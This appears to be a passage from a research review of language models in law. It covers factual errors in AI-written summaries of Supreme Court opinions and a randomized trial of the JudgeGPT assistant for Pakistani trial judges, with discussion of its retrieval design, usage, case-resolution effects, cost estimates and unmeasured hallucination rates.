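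The same summary defines a "but-for cause" as "the direct cause" of an outcome, but the Supreme Court explains that an event can have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and another fails to signal, each may be a but-for cause of the crash. This mattered in *Bostock* because an employer breaks the law even if the worker's sex was only one of several reasons for the firing.

Two more summaries garble legal ideas. The one for *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), a case about union fees, says that most Justices thought a precedent did not apply, but three paragraphs later it says that the Court overruled that precedent. Lawyers distinguish the two because a precedent that does not apply in one case remains good law for others. The summary of *Riley v. California* (2014) says that a proposed limit on phone searches would violate "the categorical-rule law". There is no such law, and the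 Court was expressing its preference for clear rules that police can follow.

Each of these summaries gives the right overall direction of the ruling, so a reader of any of them could still answer the survey's question correctly. This may also explain the reviewer's verdict, since someone who knows the cases well can recognize the main argument in a summary and be satisfied without checking each sentence. Ash and his coauthors say that methods for assessing factual validity will be important for using such summaries at scale.

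### Error rates in other tests

Heddaya and colleagues looked for factual errors more systematically. They collected 25,600 Supreme Court opinions with their syllabuses and had law students compare summaries for 33 of the cases. For each case, a student read the opinion, ranked five summaries of it without knowing who or what had written them, and reported how many false facts each summary contained. Some cases went to more than one student, for a total of 57 readings.

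The students found at least one factual error in roughly 20% of the summaries by Mistral 7B, a small open model that the researchers had fine-tuned on syllabuses. That estimate is based on 57 readings, so the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 30%. GPT-4 Turbo was about as accurate as the syllabuses and the Oyez summaries, and the students usually ranked it higher for clarity.

GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes were subtler than Mistral's. In one case, the Supreme Court reversed a lower court on a separate constitutional point, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the Court had rejected the lower court's reasoning. Mistral also misstated what had happened to cases in the lower courts, as in the *Bostock* summary, and cited precedents incorrectly.

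These results are reassuring about GPT-4 but do not apply directly to Ash's summaries. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the majority opinion for legal professionals, while Ash's pipeline started from the syllabus and then rewrote its own output in simpler words. That extra step could introduce more errors.

Fine-tuned Mistral made more factual errors than GPT-4 Turbo but scored higher on most automatic measures of overlap with the syllabus. Grades assigned by GPT-4 matched the students' rankings no better overall than the traditional scores did.

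All of these models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. Landmark cases are also easier to summarize, because a model's training data probably includes many discussions of them. *Gavel* (2026), a newer benchmark that uses checklists to evaluate summaries of long legal cases, reduces this advantage by focusing on civil rights cases filed in 2025, which are less likely to be covered in training data.

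### A larger trial of understanding and trust

Ash and his co-authors registered a much larger follow-up in November 2025, with two survey experiments planned to run until the end of July 2026. The registration, *Complexity, Simplification, and Court Approval* (Ash, 2025), describes a harder test of understanding than the two-option question. In the first experiment, 1,500 people each answer four questions from the bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers. For each question, they are randomly assigned no summary, a legal-language summary, a plain-language summary, or a choice of whether to read a summary and which one. The no-summary condition lets researchers measure how much people learn from reading a summary. An inaccurate summary might also lower scores if the error concerns the point in the question.

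The second experiment tests whether plain summaries change what people think of the Court. Between 6,000 and 10,000 people read a legal-language summary of a majority opinion, a plain one or a control text, then give their views on the decision and the Court's legitimacy. If the prompt still instructs the model to persuade readers that the majority was right, higher approval could result from the persuasion rather than from a better understanding of the law. The registry entry, last updated on November 10, 2025, contains no results.

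## Field evidence from an AI assistant for judges in Pakistan

In his third project, Ash studied judges who used a language model in their own cases. He built JudgeGPT, an assistant for Pakistan's trial judges, with the economist Sultan Mehmood and Christoph Goessmann, and they tested it in a randomized trial. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports that districts resolved more cases where more judges had the tool and were trained to use it, with no sign that decisions got worse.

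Pakistan's courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024, 82% of them in the trial courts. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. It kept the common-law system inherited from British rule, so its trial judges rely on precedent, usually with little research support. Some judges were already using commercial chatbots, which often made up Pakistani cases, according to *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

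### How JudgeGPT answers a question

JudgeGPT is a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system built on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. It searches 128,292 court opinions from 1900 to 2024 and 943 statutes. About 85% of the opinions come from easylaw.ai, a database that Pakistani judges often use when drafting. The rest come from the Supreme Court and two provincial High Courts.

The researchers cut every document into chunks of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Neighboring chunks overlap by 128 tokens, so that text near a cut keeps some of its context. If a judge asks for robbery cases from the 2000s, the system works in four steps:

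1. It turns the question into search terms.
2. BM25 ranks the chunks by those terms and returns the ten best.
3. The system adds these chunks, about 10,000 tokens in all, to the judge's question. It also adds hidden instructions, including one to "make sure to only cite cases given to you".
4. GPT-4 writes an answer with footnotes, which the judge can open to read the source.

BM25 did poorly on LePaRD, where the query was the text before a quotation. It may do better with search terms chosen for the purpose. Mehmood and colleagues do not report how often the search finds the right cases.

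The instruction about citations reduces the risk of invented cases but cannot rule them out, because the model may not follow it. The instructions also allow answers based on "current Pakistan law", so the model can use what it learned in training when the search finds nothing useful. The paper describes no program that checks the citations in an answer and no filter for overruled cases, so the judge has to check the sources.

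### Who got the tool, and when

Ash and Mehmood (2024) registered the trial in January 2024 under the same title, *Courts of Tomorrow*. They planned to recruit about 800 judges and give half of them the tool. An update to the registration, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), reports that they randomly split the first 980 volunteers into two halves in February. One half got JudgeGPT and a course immediately, and the other half was to wait until November as a control group.

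Demand then rose sharply, and the judiciary asked for a second round of recruitment. The researchers revised the random assignment in April 2024. The final sample had 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, in three arms:

- **JudgeGPT with targeted training (1,197 judges).** The course taught judges to use the tool for research, summarizing and drafting, and to check its answers for made-up citations.
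- **JudgeGPT with a general course (180 judges).** This course covered technology and law, including the biases of AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT.
- **The general course only (182 judges).** These judges were the control group.

The Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges, asked for the uneven split because so many judges wanted the tool and the targeted course. Ash taught all six lectures in each course. The targeted course ran on Zoom in 90-minute evening sessions over three weeks, with homework and a final project.

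The judges started at different times:

| Start of course | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 487 | Yes | Targeted |
| September 2024 | 492 | Yes | Targeted |
| February 2025 | 218 | Yes | Targeted |
| February 2025 | 180 | Yes | General |
| February 2025 | 182 | No | General |

All 979 judges who started in 2024 got the targeted course. It appears that only the 580 who started in 2025 could have been assigned to any of the three arms. The fairest comparison between the arms is therefore among those 580, a much smaller sample than the headline number.

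### How much judges used it

Targeted training greatly increased judges' use of the assistant. Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, while those who took the general course had sent fewer than 50. Mehmood and colleagues describe this as a fourfold increase. Part of the gap came from coursework, because the targeted course included five assignments that required AI, but the gap kept widening after the course ended.

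Use has since fallen. The number of judges and other users who logged in each month peaked at 692 in March 2025, about half of the registered accounts. By May 2026 it was 234, or 15%. Monthly prompts fell from about 26,500 to 3,200 over the same period. Some judges may have moved to newer commercial chatbots, but the paper gives no reason for the decline.

In the follow-up survey, 55% of judges in the control group said they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week, though they had no access to JudgeGPT. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever other tools judges could find, rather than with no AI.

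Among judges who got JudgeGPT and targeted training, the share of frequent users was about 14 percentage points higher. When the researchers limited the targeted-training group to judges who started in February 2025 and kept the other two arms, the difference fell to about 8 points and was no longer statistically significant. The paper's check that survey respondents were comparable across arms is also hard to interpret, because it covers 286 judges, only five of whom had JudgeGPT with the general course, while the survey results cover 1,070.

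### What judges asked for

The researchers used a language model to sort judges' prompts by task. For the average judge, the conversations broke down as follows:

| Task | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| General legal questions | 40% |
| Improving a text the judge had written | 17% |
| Writing a new text | 15% |
| Finding cases or statutes | 12% |
| Deciding a specific case | 8% |
| Summarizing or answering questions about a document | 4% |

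The rest included translation, criticism of legal arguments and personal questions, such as how to become Chief Justice of Pakistan.

Compared with access and the general course, targeted training shifted judges' use toward editing and summarizing and away from general legal questions, though these were still by far the most common use. The targeted training had recommended editing and summarizing as useful and low-risk, and had warned that models often make things up when answering open questions. A judge can compare an edited paragraph with the original, but checking a statement of the law requires research.

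In about a fifth of prompts, judges asked the AI to do a central part of their job and gave it little guidance beyond the facts. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a family business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Others asked for the reasoning or the whole judgment. The IEEE Spectrum article reports that training reduced this kind of delegation. The logs record what judges asked for, but not whether they adopted the answer.

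### More cases resolved

The main result concerns the number of cases courts resolved. Pakistan publishes these figures by district, not by judge, so the researchers could not directly compare judges who had JudgeGPT with those who did not. Instead, they calculated the share of each district's judges who started with JudgeGPT in March 2024 and tested whether districts with a higher share resolved more cases that year. The analysis covers 118 districts from 2021 to 2024 and adjusts for lasting differences between districts, nationwide changes from year to year, and the number of judges and vacancies.

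The model estimates that a district would resolve 9,239 more cases a year if all its judges had JudgeGPT and targeted training. In the median district, about 20% of judges had both, which gives 1,848 extra cases, a 6.3% increase on the average of about 29,200. The economist David Autor, who did not co-write the paper, told IEEE Spectrum that the increase was credible but not overwhelming.

The effect per judge is much larger than 6.3%, because only a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that each trained judge resolved 38.5 more cases a month, a third more than the usual 115. That seems high for the amount of use. From March to August 2024, when the March group were almost the only users, each registered account averaged about ten conversations a month. If JudgeGPT caused the whole increase, each conversation would have led to almost four extra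 resolved cases. The course may also have helped judges work faster in other ways or use other AI tools better, or the estimate may be too high.

There are several reasons for caution:

- **Volunteering was not random.** Chance decided which volunteers started in March, but not how many judges in each district volunteered. Districts with keen judges may have adopted other reforms in 2024 too. The controls do not include the number of volunteers.
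- **A second group started in the same year.** The 492 judges who began in September count as untreated, although they had the tool for the last months of 2024. They came from the same registration drive, so many probably worked in the same districts as the March group. Some of their extra cases may therefore count toward the March group's effect.
- **National totals swing widely.** Courts resolved 1.8 million cases in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024. With swings this large, districts can easily diverge for reasons unrelated to JudgeGPT.
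- **The published data contain an error or an unexplained change of units.** The summary table gives the "share" of trained judges a maximum of 48, though a share cannot exceed 1. If the main analysis used those values, a few large districts could have had far too much influence on the result.

Some of the paper's checks support the result. Districts with many trained judges looked similar to the others before the trial, and the estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time. A different model, based on the number of trained judges, also showed an increase, but the estimate was less precise. An increase in resolved cases is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

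The case data also cannot show that targeted training was necessary, because they end in 2024, before judges in the other two arms had started. The evidence that training matters comes from how much judges used the tool, so access with only the general course might also have increased the number of resolved cases.

### The estimated saving

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT saves about $38.50 for every dollar spent on it. They assume that a trained judge resolves 153.5 cases a month instead of 115, so eight judges can do the work of ten. The two salaries saved come to $24,646 a year. JudgeGPT costs $6.50 per active user per month, or $624 a year for eight judges, so the net saving is $24,022.

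This estimate depends on the uncertain effect per judge. The cost covers only computing and related services, not the staff who built and maintain the tool or the course that taught judges to use it. At a cost of $20 per user, the saving falls to about $11.80 per dollar spent. No court employed fewer judges, and given the backlog, none is likely to. Ash and his coauthors accept that the figure estimates the value of extra capacity, not money the courts have saved. The practical benefit would be shorter waits for people with pending cases.

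### Did the decisions get worse?

To check whether resolving cases faster led to more wrong decisions, the researchers first looked at appeals. The sample had about 19 appeals for every 1,000 resolved cases. The rate was slightly lower in districts with more trained judges, by less than 1% for a typical difference in exposure. This difference was only marginally significant, and it was not significant after the strictest statistical corrections.

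Appeals are a weak measure of errors. The data cover appeals within the district courts, not reviews by the High Courts, which can take years. Someone who loses a case because of a made-up precedent may not notice that it was made up, or may not be able to afford an appeal. The number of appeals also does not show how many succeeded.

The researchers then compared judgments each judge had written before and after the course. Trial judgments in Pakistan are not systematically available online, so judges submitted their own as part of the course. GPT-5-mini chose the better judgment in each pair, based on clarity, facts and legal reasoning. It chose the later judgment in about 59% of pairs for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, versus 42% in the control group.

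This is weak evidence of an improvement. The analysis covers only 259 judges, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 34 percentage points. About half of the difference comes from the control group, whose later judgments did worse than their earlier ones. Judges may also have chosen their best work to submit, and those with JudgeGPT could have polished theirs with extra care for a course about AI.

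Two Pakistani lawyers checked the ratings by comparing 90 pairs of judgments without knowing which judgment in each pair came first. Excluding ties, they agreed with GPT-5-mini 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%). Random choices would agree half the time. The lawyers' check does not rule out a bias toward AI-written prose. A detection tool classed more of the text as AI-generated in judgments by judges who had JudgeGPT, and a GPT model may favor that style.

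The researchers also found no clear change in gender or religious bias, again using GPT-5-mini to score the judgments. John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology at La Trobe University, told IEEE Spectrum that the courts had clearly become faster, but it was less clear whether the quality of justice had improved.

Another limitation is that Ash helped build the tool, taught the courses and evaluated the results. Judges who liked him, or who hoped to win one of the trips to Zurich offered to the best participants, might have given more favorable survey answers. The control group had the same teacher and the same chance of a trip, which reduces this problem, and the case numbers come from official records rather than the survey. It is unclear whether judges would use the tool as much with another teacher.

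### The missing hallucination rate

The paper does not measure how often JudgeGPT cites cases that do not exist or do not support its answer. The closest measure is the number of references to statutes and precedents in each judgment, which would include any made-up cases. That number did not change significantly.

Ash told IEEE Spectrum that the way to fix hallucinations "isn't just more intelligent models" but connecting models to a tool that can search for sources and verify them. His view is reasonable, but other legal tools that use RAG still hallucinate, and JudgeGPT automates only the search, leaving busy judges to verify the sources. According to the article, the researchers do not report hallucination rates. One judge in the trial told the magazine that instead of reading ten pages of a precedent, "now I ask JudgeGPT to just summarize it". A judge who does that may miss an error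 even when the footnote links to the right case.

Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to "trust-but-verify" AI output, according to the news outlet Nukta. The researchers could test how much verification is needed. They have records of about 135,000 conversations, so lawyers could check the citations in a random sample of answers and then look for false citations in the judgments that the same judges submitted.

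*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure errors more directly. Courts give default judgments when a defendant does not respond. The study had 66 law students check debt cases against a list of legal requirements, with or without an AI assistant, and compared their answers with a key prepared by trained reviewers. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster. They caught most of its mistakes but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students without it got right.
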